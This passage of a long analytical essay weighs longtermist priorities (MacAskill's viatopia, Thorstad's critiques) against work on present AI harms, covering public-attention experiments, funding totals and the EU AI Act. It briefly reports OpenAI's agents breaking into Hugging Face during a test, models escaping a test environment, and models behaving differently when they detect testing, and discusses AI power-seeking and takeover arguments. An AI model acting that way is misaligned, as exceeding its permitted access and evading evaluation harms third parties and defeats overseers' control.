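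The percentages also have an unusual meaning. The best feasible future is one that turns out better than 99.99% of the ways things could go. A future is worth 10% if it is as good as a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. Anyone who thinks a typical surviving future is worth 10% should consider a 15% chance of the best future, with an 85% chance of extinction, better than having the typical future for certain. MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse admit that a view with such implications isn't intuitively obvious, and add that it could still be wrong to take the gamble on other people's behalf. Many people would want much better odds before they gave up a decent future, which means they value it at far more than 10%.

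The formula also leaves out everyone alive today, because it measures only the value of the long-run future. The deaths of eight billion people in an extinction don't count as a loss, which is a large omission for someone planning the next ten years. MacAskill acknowledges that obligations to people now living generally favour work on survival.

The definition of "survival" is also odd. A future counts as a failure to survive if it is certain to have less than about 0.1% of the best feasible value. For someone who thinks twice as many happy people are twice as good, a populated galaxy could be billions of times better than a populated solar system. On that view, a contented civilization that permanently committed itself to staying near the Sun would not have "survived".

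The case for flourishing is stronger if worlds at greater risk of catastrophe also tend to have worse futures. A world that comes close to destroying itself is probably badly run in other ways, so rescuing it may save a poor future. MacAskill and Trammell imagine that the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19%, or badly run, with a 38% risk and a future worth 1%. If people avert a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that they are in the badly run world, and the future they have saved is worth only 1.9% on average. In this example, making survival certain is worth about as much as raising the value of surviving futures by half a percentage point, compared with 2.5 points if risk and value were unrelated. But the link could also run the other way, because the dangers and the benefits might both be greatest if very capable AI turns out to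 need little computing power.

### Why a near-best future may be a narrow target

MacAskill and Moorhouse define a near-best future as one with at least 90% of the best feasible value, and they think people are unlikely to reach one by accident. Their first reason is that most people since the invention of farming have lived in societies with slavery, the subjugation of women, cruel punishments or other grave wrongs, and often even the victims didn't see that these were wrong. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that factory farming is a comparable mistake today. People with quite different values also think the present world has gone badly wrong. An environmentalist would point to vanishing species, a socialist to inequality, and an opponent of abortion to more than 70 million abortions a year.

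Moorhouse and MacAskill then imagine a "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion happy people live more or less as they like, at peace, on an unspoiled Earth or beyond it. This future could still lose most of its possible value while its citizens remained content. They might own conscious digital minds, or give them the vote and soon be outnumbered by beings with no interest in human values. They might fill the world with machines that feel bliss but have no friendships or knowledge. The first people to reach other star systems might keep all of them for themselves.

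Some of these choices have no answer that is safe by everyone's values. Settling the stars would be a disaster to someone who wants the universe left wild, but someone who wants as many good lives as possible would think the same of leaving them empty.

A single flaw does so much damage in their account because they suggest that the different things that make a future good may multiply rather than add up. In their toy model, each factor, such as freedom or happiness, gets a random score between 0 and 1, and the value of the future is the product of the scores. The table compares this with taking the average of the scores, for five factors:

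| How the five scores combine | Typical (mean) value | Best feasible value | Typical as a share of best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply them | 0.03 | 0.64 | 5% |
| Average them | 0.50 | 0.92 | 55% |

Perfecting the future is more than 70 times as valuable as raising the chance of survival from 80% to 100% if the scores multiply, but only about three times as valuable if they are averaged. MacAskill and Moorhouse support multiplication with the example of a person with a good job and a happy family whose severe chronic pain may make their life far worse. The example is convincing for pain, but a person with no interest in art can still have a wonderful life, so some factors probably multiply and others add. The toy model also assumes that the scores are independent, but a wise society would probably do well on many of them at once.

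Even if few possible futures are close to ideal, people might reach one by aiming for it. Brobin (2026), in *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, explains why MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that enough people will aim for one. People today agree that health and money are good partly because these help with almost any goal. With far better technology, they could pursue their final goals directly and might find that they disagree completely. Trade could let people with different goals each get most of what they want, such as nature reserves on Earth for some and cities around distant stars for others. But people who can bargain can also make threats, for instance to create suffering unless others give in.

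### Viatopia

Aiming straight at the best future looks hopeless if nobody can describe it. MacAskill agrees, and in a January 2026 piece for Forethought he proposed that society aim instead for a viatopia, an intermediate state from which it can find its own way to a near-best future. Similarly, a teenager who has no idea what career to choose can still benefit from a good education.

A utopian blueprint specifies an ideal society in advance, and MacAskill expects that any utopia people designed today would appal their wiser descendants. Under Popper's piecemeal engineering, people deal with the most urgent problems one at a time, without specifying an ideal. People pursuing viatopia also leave the ideal open, but they try to put society in a good position to choose one.

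To answer that, MacAskill adapts an idea from John Rawls, who used the term "primary goods" for things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill's "societal primary goods" are things that would help a society whatever future it was aiming for:

- material abundance
- scientific knowledge and technological capability
- the ability to avoid war and other wasteful competition
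- the ability to benefit from trade
- very low levels of catastrophic risk

His provisional list also includes conditions that help a society choose its direction. Many different futures should remain possible, and people should have the ability and the motivation to reflect on their values. Better arguments should win out over time, and the arrangement should be hard to overturn.

Piecemeal reformers can sometimes decide whether to speed AI up, to cure diseases and create wealth sooner, or slow it down, to gain wisdom and security first. MacAskill argues that they have no basis for this choice, but he is only partly right. Suppose faster development would bring cures five years earlier, saving ten million lives in each of those years, but would raise the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. A reformer who cares only about people now alive can compare 50 million lives saved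 with about 82 million expected deaths, and will choose to slow down.

Now suppose faster development instead adds one percentage point to the chance of a permanent dictatorship that keeps everyone healthy and well fed. Counting deaths, as the reformer does, gives no reason to slow down for this risk, but wanting to keep futures open does. MacAskill's list is not enough to decide the question either, because he doesn't say how much risk to accept for faster abundance. It is probably best to avoid the mistake that people couldn't correct later. Delaying a cure is a terrible loss to those who die waiting, but later generations can still have it, whereas nobody can undo a permanent dictatorship.

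Reaching viatopia might also require the kind of decision it is supposed to postpone. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that very low catastrophic risk may depend on large, irreversible choices about world government or the use of AI. It is also unclear who would decide when people had reflected enough.

The post nevertheless gives three reasons to work out what good futures might look like. People can reason backwards from a good outcome to the institutions it needs, which they can't do if their only goal is to avoid disaster. Humanity could avoid every obvious catastrophe and still fall far short of what is possible. And some people find it paralysing to think only about catastrophe.

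The exercise is most clearly useful when different visions require the same thing. One vision in the post relies on abundance to make cooperation more rewarding than conflict. Another would let communities live by their own values, as long as members can leave. A third resembles viatopia. All three would benefit from better tools for forecasting, negotiating and checking that others keep their promises, so people can build those tools without first agreeing on a vision. According to the post, most visions describe an attractive future but don't explain how to reach it through a period when AI is improving fast and it is unsettled who will hold power. This omission is serious because that period may be the next ten years.

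### Whether anyone can predict such distant effects

One objection is that the effects of present choices fade or become impossible to foresee. Greaves and MacAskill accept this for some choices, but they think it is false of a society's spending because of persistent states. They also discuss a harder version of the objection. People in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the far future might have spread Christianity by force, and they would have missed the value of modern science because they couldn't imagine it. People today may be just as ignorant of what matters most.

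Greaves and MacAskill reply that people can only act on what they have reason to believe, and can allow for possibilities they haven't thought of. They add that if no known action helps, a society could pay for research or save money until it finds one that does. A critic therefore has to show that no useful action is available now and that nobody is likely to find one later.

This reply works better for survival than for flourishing. A medieval doctor who stopped a plague that would have killed everyone would have done good by almost any later standard, but a medieval ruler who fixed society's values permanently would have done great harm. MacAskill's series promises to show that people this century can *predictably* influence the value of the far future, but Brobin finds no argument in it that the influence is predictable. MacAskill describes how AI-run institutions, rulers who never die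 or the settlement of space could make a choice last, but this doesn't show which choice is better. The objection is weakest against efforts to prevent permanent rule by one person or group, since people can be fairly confident that such rule would be bad without knowing what the best future is.

### Tiny chances of enormous gains

Suppose someone can either save a thousand people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10¹⁸). The gamble saves a thousand times as many people on average, but almost certainly saves nobody. Many people think it is at least permissible to save the thousand. If they are right, the size of the future doesn't always justify working on a tiny chance of protecting it.

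Greaves and MacAskill consider this one of the most plausible ways for their argument to fail. Part of their answer comes from the philosophers Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, who imagine a chain of gambles. The first offers a modest benefit for certain. Each later one has a very slightly lower chance of success but a far larger prize, until the last offers an almost negligible chance of an enormous prize. If every step is an improvement, the last gamble is better than the first. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to say that at some step no prize, however large, could make up for a tiny drop in probability. That seems unreasonable too, so every theory has an awkward result.

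The more practical reply is that the probabilities needn't be tiny. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, $1 billion spent on AI safety has at least a one-in-100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe. People wear seat belts to guard against smaller risks, such as the roughly one-in-a-million risk of dying on a 500-mile drive. A donor who gives $10,000 has only about a one-in-ten-billion chance of making the difference, so the objection is stronger for individuals than for governments.

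This reply is enough to defend spending on AI safety, but it doesn't make the very large estimates of future lives more reliable, and AlgorithmWatch's charge of false precision applies to them too. A government can avoid the problem by counting only people alive today. A one-in-100,000 cut in the risk of extinction saves about 82,000 of them on average, at a cost of roughly $12,000 each. That is three times the price of saving a life with bednets, but far less than rich countries routinely spend to prevent a death at home.

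### Thorstad's criticisms

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) argues that longtermists greatly overstate the value of reducing existential risk. First, they calculate the value of cutting humanity's total risk across all future centuries, but most policies reduce risk only for a limited period. Second, they ignore the background risk from dangers that the policy doesn't affect. Third, they neglect how populations change. Greaves and MacAskill's scenarios, for example, fill each world to its carrying capacity, although people in richer societies tend to have fewer children.

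A simple example shows how much the first two points matter. Suppose humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction every century, forever, and each century it survives contains ten billion lives. If it survives this century, it will survive four more on average, so about 50 billion lives depend on its surviving this one. Cutting this century's risk by one millionth of one percentage point would then save an expected 500 lives, compared with Bostrom's 100 million.

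Longtermists can reply that the present may be unusually dangerous. If the risk fell to one in a million per century after this one, humanity could expect to last about a million centuries, and the same small cut in risk would again be worth 100 million lives. Even if this had only a 1% chance of being true, the cut would be worth about a million lives in expectation. The dispute therefore depends on whether risk will fall and stay low for an extremely long time, and nobody has good evidence about that. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025) rejects Thorstad's conclusion and mentions the possibility of 10⁵² future lives. With that many lives at stake, even a tiny chance of lasting safety would restore Bostrom's case, but the argument would then depend on tiny probabilities.

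Thorstad's criticisms weaken the case for putting either long-run aim ahead of present needs, but they don't help much in choosing between the two aims. If humanity is likely to die out in 500 years, a better future is also likely to last only 500 years.

Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) questions the familiar argument that advanced AI will seek power because power helps with almost any goal. Thorstad answers that money would help him with many of his goals too, but he wouldn't rob a bank for it, because he also cares about other people and the law. To predict catastrophe, researchers would have to show that AI systems would want power enough to permanently disempower humanity to get it. He finds that neither the informal arguments nor a leading mathematical theorem shows this. If the danger is less likely than longtermists think, problems such as poverty and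 present harms from AI become relatively more important.

Thorstad is right that the stronger claim needs its own argument, but some of his reassurance is weak. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours in order to cure cancer faster, and it refused for sensible moral reasons. A model's answer to a question is poor evidence of what it will do while trying to finish a task, as OpenAI's agents showed when they hacked Hugging Face. But the hack was very far from an attempt to take over the world, so it doesn't refute him. His argument also doesn't address the danger that people will use obedient AI to make their own power permanent.

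### What people can do about flourishing

MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his own view concerns tractability, meaning how much progress extra work would bring. A foundation can stockpile masks or pay for safety research without anyone's permission, but rules about AI rights or the ownership of space require governments to agree. Some improvements would also meet opposition. If conscious AI systems deserved rights, their owners would have a financial reason to deny it. The work may also come too late. MacAskill and Trammell wrote in August 2025 that such work looks better if AGI is at least three years away, and by late 2026 some forecasters expected AI to outdo the best human researchers in 2027.

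MacAskill and Trammell reply that work on AI takeover looked just as hopeless in its early days, when there were only one or two places to donate or find a job. Years of research and new organizations made progress possible, and MacAskill and Trammell expect the same for work on ideal long-run outcomes. People can also start on small versions of the larger problems. Developers already have to decide what values to give their models, and governments will soon have to decide who may mine asteroids.

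Their numbers don't quite fit their conclusion, however. They estimate that the problem of a disappointing future is about 100 times as large as the problem of not surviving, 10 to 100 times as neglected, and 10 to 100 times less tractable. The last two factors roughly cancel out, so work on flourishing should do about 100 times as much good as the same amount of work on survival. They conclude only that the two are "at least in the same ballpark". That caution is sensible, because nobody has measured any of the three factors, but it means the arithmetic supports their conclusion less than it seems to.

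### Who gets to choose

Even if people could steer towards an ideal future, somebody would have to decide what counts as one. A reader of Forethought's newsletter objected to the "usual ambiguous use of 'we'" in MacAskill's essay, and doubted that people who can't agree on anything important would ever reach a consensus about the future. Another was concerned that most visions of life after AGI seem to come from the heads of the leading AI companies, such as Amodei, Altman and Hassabis. They have a great deal of power over the outcome and a commercial interest in it, and the public didn't elect them.

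MacAskill replies that viatopia doesn't require anyone to choose the ideal now, because it aims to let many moral views flourish and leave the largest decisions to a wiser and more inclusive process. He also suggests that governments make explicitly temporary agreements, so that nobody settles permanent questions in a hurry.

This answers only part of the objection, because a viatopia isn't neutral. Someone who believes a sacred text has already revealed how people should live may see no benefit in endless reflection on values, and someone who wants a simple rural life may not want technological progress. Somebody would also have to write and enforce the rules for the debate. If communities could live by their own values but had to let dissatisfied members leave, they would need an authority strong enough to protect the right to leave, and nobody could opt out of that authority.

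Every government faces a version of this problem, and democracies handle it by letting people vote their rulers out and change the rules. The lack of a mandate is therefore a much stronger objection to decisions that later voters can't reverse than to research on what a good future might be. The objection also applies to companies with no philosophy of the future, since they too could make choices about AI that nobody can undo.

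## Whether the two goals compete or support each other

People who work on present harms often complain that talk of catastrophe makes their job harder. Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, interviewed Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school. He said people should "obviously" worry about an apocalypse, but that he had a thousand other worries, such as jobs, that nobody could discuss if the panic were all about extinction. He wants policies that encourage companies to use AI to help workers rather than replace them. He would also like people to think about how AI could tutor any child or improve ordinary health care, and he thinks fear of extinction crowds out discussion of these benefits too.

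Marcus was harsher in September 2026, claiming that a decade of warnings has mainly made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, because venture capitalists "toss in billions more" every time someone predicts the end of humanity. He adds in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that the noise has drowned out calmer predictions.

Crowding out means that one concern takes attention, money or political effort that another would otherwise have received. It is hard to prove because no one can observe what the other concern would have received. Suppose newspapers print 100 articles a month about AI's present harms and 20 about extinction, and a year later they print 150 about each. Present harms have fallen from 83% of the coverage to half, but the number of articles about them has risen by 50. If newspapers would have printed 200 articles about present harms without the talk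 of extinction, that talk reduced the coverage by 50 articles. If they would have printed only 120, it added 30, perhaps by making editors more interested in AI.

Whether the two goals compete may also depend on whether the resource is attention, money or legislative time. A person can worry about both present harms and long-run outcomes, but a donor can't give the same dollar to both, and a parliament can consider only a limited number of bills.

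### Public attention

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read five about AI's immediate risks or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that the groups would differ only in what they read about.

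Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much impact they would have. In the third experiment, which asked about all three, people thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones and more likely to do so, whichever headlines they had seen. They gave the two kinds of harm similar scores for impact. The table shows how the existential headlines changed people's ratings, compared with the control group:

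| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
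| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

(A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many, three or four would pass the usual 5% test by luck, so the p-values need adjusting upwards.)

The only result that fits Mollick's complaint is the fall of 0.42 points in the impact people expected from immediate harms. This fall just missed significance at the 5% level, and the larger third experiment found no such fall, but that experiment had no British participants, so it can't show whether Britons react differently. The experiments are good evidence that a frightening headline doesn't make people forget about bias or job losses. Hoes is careful to say in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic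 Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

But the experiments didn't test everything that critics mean by distraction. Participants saw a handful of headlines once, and most of the questions let them give every risk a high score. The researchers also asked everyone about immediate harms, whereas in real life an editor may print a story about extinction instead of one about biased hiring software, and readers who never hear about the software can't worry about it. The experiments also didn't have anyone divide a budget or draft a law. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, treats the effect on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as an open question. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make well-documented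 harms less visible.

Messages about extinction do badly when people compare them with other messages about AI. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 to find out which messages would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. They wrote three messages on each of six themes. Each person completed 15 rounds, picking the most and least compelling of four messages each time. Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by children and then weapons of mass destruction. Existential risk came last, behind inequality and mental health. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

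Three messages are a small sample of what someone could say about a theme. One unpopular line about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, and a better line about extinction might have raised the average for that theme. The survey also took place almost a year before Coxon's resignation post reached 150 million views. Choosing a message also isn't the same as signing a petition.

Still, the result suggests that concern about extinction is unlikely to draw much public support away from present harms. Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for campaigning and communications groups and for CFG, hope that public anger about jobs and children will create demand for laws that also reduce catastrophic risk. They point out that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported suicides involving chatbots. Whether the plan works depends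 on which laws follow. An age limit for companion chatbots does nothing to stop someone building a biological weapon, but a law that lets inspectors examine a company's models could help with both present harms and catastrophic risk.

Some older evidence, now mainly of historical interest, comes from 2023, the year of the pause letter and the statement on extinction. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis from that year which found that Google searches about AI ethics and related harms held steady or grew, and that organizations working on them kept attracting grants. This is evidence that talk of extinction did not dramatically crowd out concern about present harms. But interest in almost everything about AI was rising after ChatGPT's release, so searches about present harms might have grown even more without the talk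 of extinction.

### Money

Funding for work on catastrophic risk is growing fast. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists thirteen funders, which gave roughly $570 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, accounts for $1 billion of the 2026 figure. The totals are rough because some grants between funders are counted twice and Coefficient's money is for catastrophic risks in general, not just AI. Even so, Marcus's guess that "Doomers" have raised perhaps a billion dollars so far looks too low.

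No comparable total seems to exist for work on present harms. The nearest figure is for Humanity AI, a coalition of ten American foundations. Omidyar Network's *Humanity AI launches $500 million commitment to mobilize civil society* (2025) announced that the coalition would spend $500 million over five years, or an average of $100 million a year. *Humanity AI's First $18M* (Griffin, 2026) reports that its first grants, in May 2026, came to $18.1 million. Some of the $500 million will go to aims other than stopping harm, since the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI commits $500 million to build a people-centered future for AI* also mentions the arts and human creativity.

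On these figures, the catastrophe side will spend more than eighteen times as much in 2026 as Humanity AI's yearly average, but the ratio is misleading because it compares most of one field with a single coalition from the other. It also leaves out spending on police who investigate deepfakes, courts that hear discrimination cases and company staff who remove abusive material. Some funders belong on both sides. The OpenAI Foundation, which Manifund expects to give $250 million in 2026, includes AI's impact on young people in the same programme as biological threats and model safety.

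A gap in funding doesn't show that one side took money from the other. A foundation that moves $10 million from research on biased software to research on AI takeover is crowding out the first, but a billionaire who gives $10 million to takeover research instead of spending it on himself is not. AI safety is one of about a dozen causes that Coefficient supports, so its grants probably compete with its other causes more than with help for deepfake victims. It has also linked its AI work to a present need outside AI. In October 2026 it said that when it invests in a for-profit AI or biosecurity company, it will by default donate its shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that its policy grants stay independent of any financial interest in the company.

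The two goals may compete more for people than for money. The organization that runs the Survival and Flourishing Fund advertises engineering jobs at $250,000 to $350,000 a year. A charity that audits hiring software would struggle to match that salary, and an engineer can only work for one of them at a time.

Marcus's separate claim about venture capital is that warnings enrich the companies whose products do the harm. Swoboda and colleagues examine a similar argument and find no evidence for it. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion between 2022 and 2023, when warnings of extinction also multiplied, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both, since it impressed investors and alarmed researchers. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so they aren't neutral. But ChatGPT came out several months before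 the letter, which supports their explanation. Marcus could still be right that warnings added to the investment. To find out, someone would have to compare investors' reactions to a famous warning and to an impressive new model.

### Legislators' time

Swoboda and colleagues also doubt that concern about extinction has taken over lawmaking. In 2024 California governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Britain's House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers, though it accepted that a catastrophe couldn't be ruled out.

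These examples show that legislators didn't abandon present harms, but work on those harms may still have lost something, because even a bill the governor vetoes uses up hearings and expert advice. Jess Whittlestone, who helped write the paper on "near-term" and "long-term" labels, was advising British officials before the government's 2023 AI summit. She told TIME that she had mostly worked on extreme risks herself but was "almost worrying" that attention to them had gone too far. She thought inequality, disinformation and the concentration of power were getting less attention in British policy at the time than safety and security. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a summit naturally concentrates on global dangers, as climate summits do. That is a fair defence of one meeting, but it doesn't help much if the same few officials spend the rest of the year on the summit's subjects.

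A company could also use future risks to avoid present rules, for example by supporting a strict law that applies only to models with some capability that none yet has. Swoboda and colleagues accept that such a law could be a real distraction, but say that politicians haven't taken this approach.

### How stopping present harms can help later

Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, urged "presentists" and "futurists" to reconcile. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, argued that each group has practical reasons to follow the other's work. The policies, research directions and partnerships that people develop for today's problems could significantly affect long-term outcomes, so people who care about the long term should want to influence them. People who work on today's problems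 could also use the futurists' forecasts and contingency plans.

The two camps can cooperate even if they disagree about what matters most. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) recommends what lawyers call an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. A campaigner against biased hiring software and a researcher who fears an AI takeover could both support a law that lets inspectors test models, but they would disagree about what the inspectors should test first.

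Whittlestone acknowledges some trade-offs but thinks both camps need more oversight and accountability. Compulsory incident reporting is a good example. Once companies have to report injuries, a regulator learns which systems fail and which companies are slow to admit it, and it can use the same staff and forms for more dangerous failures. But the rules have to cover near misses too, such as when models escaped from OpenAI's test environment in May 2026.

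Some auditing skills also carry over. An inspector who has investigated a lender's software knows how to demand records, protect trade secrets and notice when a company has prepared a special version for the inspection. Those skills would be useful for testing a model that might help build weapons, although her knowledge of loan statistics would not be.

Liability gives a company a reason to be careful, but only up to a point, because the company can't pay victims more than it owns. Suppose a company with $50 billion in assets has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so society would gain from a safeguard that removed the risk for $2 billion. But the company's own expected loss is only $500 million (1% of its assets), so the safeguard would cost it four times as much as it saved. Lawsuits over present harms can therefore give companies enough reason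 to avoid ordinary accidents but too little to prevent enormous ones.

People may also be more willing to follow a government's instructions in an AI emergency if it has already protected them from fraud and fake images. This is plausible but would be hard to measure before an emergency.

Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* goes further, arguing that researchers can reduce existential risk by tackling tangible problems, without making that risk a global priority. Swoboda and colleagues examine a similar argument, that AI can't end humanity without human failings such as recklessness, which people already have other good reasons to correct. They agree that correcting these failings would prevent many serious accidents, but point out that researchers may have to study catastrophes to learn which failings matter most. For instance, rules against biased lending would give nobody a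 reason to check whether a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

### Harms that accumulate

Most stories about AI and extinction center on a single event, such as a superintelligent system seizing control. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) calls these risks decisive and distinguishes them from accumulative risks. In the accumulative kind, smaller harms build up and interact, weakening society until some trigger causes a collapse it can't recover from.

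Her example is set in 2040. Fakes have made sensible public debate almost impossible, governments watch their citizens constantly, and hackers break into homes through mirrors and refrigerators. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own more than 70% of the world's wealth. None of these harms could end civilization by itself, but they worsen the effects of an AI-driven cyberattack that cuts the power on three continents. Already unstable markets crash, years of disinformation have left people too divided to cooperate, and governments are too busy with riots at home to help one another. Regional conflicts then grow into larger wars.

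Some invented numbers show why this matters for the choice between the two goals. Suppose the chance of a severe shock this decade is 20%. A society with sound institutions fails to recover from such a shock 1% of the time, and a weakened one fails 5% of the time:

| Chance of permanent collapse | 20% chance of a shock | 10% chance of a shock |
|---|---|---|
| **Weakened institutions** | 1% | 0.5% |
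| **Sound institutions** | 0.2% | 0.1% |

In the weakened society, repairing institutions cuts the risk by four-fifths, while halving the chance of a shock cuts it only by half. So someone who cared only about existential risk might still spend most of her budget on present harms. Once she had repaired the institutions, though, halving the chance of a shock would remove only 0.1 percentage points of risk instead of 0.5. Success at either job makes the other less urgent, so the two can serve the same purpose and still compete for funding.

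To the objection that civilizations have collapsed before without ending humanity or its prospects, Kasirzadeh answers that the modern world is far more tightly connected, citing Covid-19's disruption of economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic shows that a crisis can spread across the world, but most economies recovered within a few years, so it doesn't show that the damage would be permanent. The event that triggers her catastrophe is also itself an enormous attack, so better defences for power grids might prevent the catastrophe even if nobody repaired anything else.

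Kasirzadeh also accepts that only some social harms could contribute to a collapse. Disinformation, surveillance and concentrated wealth are the main ones in her scenario, and they are among the hardest to trace to a culprit or fix within ten years. A regulator who chose present harms because they were easy to count and remedy would probably start with fake sexual images, which have little effect on whether civilization survives a blackout. The victims deserve help anyway, but the regulator shouldn't assume that helping them also prevents catastrophes.

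### Where the goals pull apart

Faster AI progress could save lives sooner but leave less time to prepare for dangerous systems. LEAP's experts, for example, expect far fewer deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 if progress is rapid, but also a higher chance of catastrophe. This conflict is mostly between preventing catastrophe and spreading benefits, because people who want to stop present harms often want companies to slow down too. The software that helped Swedish radiologists find more cancers didn't need the world's most powerful model, so a government could help hospitals adopt such tools quickly while slowing the training of the most powerful new models. The choice is harder for treatments that only much more capable AI could discover, such as many of those Amodei hopes for.

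Open models, which anyone can download and modify, create a sharper conflict between the two goals. A small hospital can run one on its own computers without sending patients' records to a technology company, and a university can study it without asking permission. But if the developer later finds that the model helps people make biological weapons, it can't recall the copies. If the model ran only on the developer's computers, the developer could fix the fault for every user at once.

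People who want to stop present harms have reasons both to support and to oppose letting anyone download AI models. Anyone who downloads an image generator can remove its safeguards and make fake sexual images, but keeping models closed leaves more power with a few companies. Waiting seems sensible because a company can release a model later but can never withdraw it, though several years of waiting could let those companies become too powerful for anyone to challenge, which might be equally hard to reverse.

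Measures against one kind of existential risk can increase the other. Kasirzadeh thinks decisive risks call for central control, with international monitoring of advanced AI and strict rules for developing it, as with nuclear weapons. For accumulative risks, she recommends a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share what they find. She wants governments to combine the two approaches. But a central authority strong enough to stop anyone from building a dangerous system would concentrate power, and a company that searches users' conversations for weapons plans has to read many innocent ones. Surveillance and the abuse of power are among the harms that accumulate in her account of accumulative risk.

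Other tasks don't overlap. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing biased and toxic material from a model's training data. That may be a priority for someone worried about discrimination but useless against a model that pursues its own goals.

This problem is worst for small regulators. Suppose a deepfake unit needs at least six people to answer victims promptly and prepare evidence, and a team that tests advanced models needs at least eight because it has to cover biology, cybersecurity and software engineering. A regulator with twelve posts can't fully staff both. If it gave each team six, the deepfake unit would work, but the testing team would miss problems.

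Countries could avoid this by sharing the testing. A model that can help design a virus in Portugal can also do so in Estonia, so both countries can rely on one set of tests. Each country would still need its own deepfake unit, because victims need someone who speaks their language and knows their courts. Sharing works only if the countries trust whoever does the testing and the developer gives the testers proper access.

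### One law for both: the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act tries to cover both kinds of risk in one law. It sorts uses of AI by how dangerous they are. It bans a few, including apps that make fake sexual images of real people (from 2 December 2026), and sets stricter rules for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, lending and policing, where mistakes already hurt people. It also regulates general-purpose models. The most capable of these could pose "systemic risk", meaning serious effects on health, safety, rights or society that spread at scale, so their developers must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model is this capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

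The definition of systemic risk covers both a biological attack and widespread damage to people's rights, so supporters of the law didn't have to agree on which was worse. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models for the whole EU, while national authorities handle most other systems. This arrangement resembles the shared testing that would help a small regulator, and it means Estonia doesn't need its own team of virologists.

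The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026, but the regulation that added the ban on sexual deepfakes also postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The Commission's stated reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply weren't ready, so the later dates are not by themselves evidence that preventing catastrophes took priority over preventing discrimination. Even so, rejected job applicants will wait longer for the new protection, and inspectors will wait longer to gain experience enforcing it.

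Sorting AI by use also makes accumulating harms easy to miss. Kasirzadeh warns that separate frameworks for separate risks leave gaps where problems can build up unnoticed. An official who examines a customer service bot, a news recommender and an advertising tool one at a time might find each fairly harmless. If thousands of such systems together make people stop believing anything they read, no single company has caused the damage. The duty to consider systemic risk applies to developers of the largest models, who may know little about how other companies' products interact with theirs.

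The Act also mainly regulates products, and it generally exempts research and testing done before a system goes on the market. This approach suits harms like biased lending, because lending software can't affect applicants until a bank uses it. It suits loss of control much less well, because that can happen during testing. OpenAI's agents were taking part in a test when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and Hugging Face had never bought or installed them.

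## What it would mean for present harms to come first

Stopping present harms and preparing for catastrophes can help each other, but someone still has to divide the money between them. "Present harms first" sounds like a rule for doing that, but it could mean any of five rules. Suppose a foundation has $100 million to spend this year on making AI go well:

| What "first" means | What the foundation does |
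|---|---|
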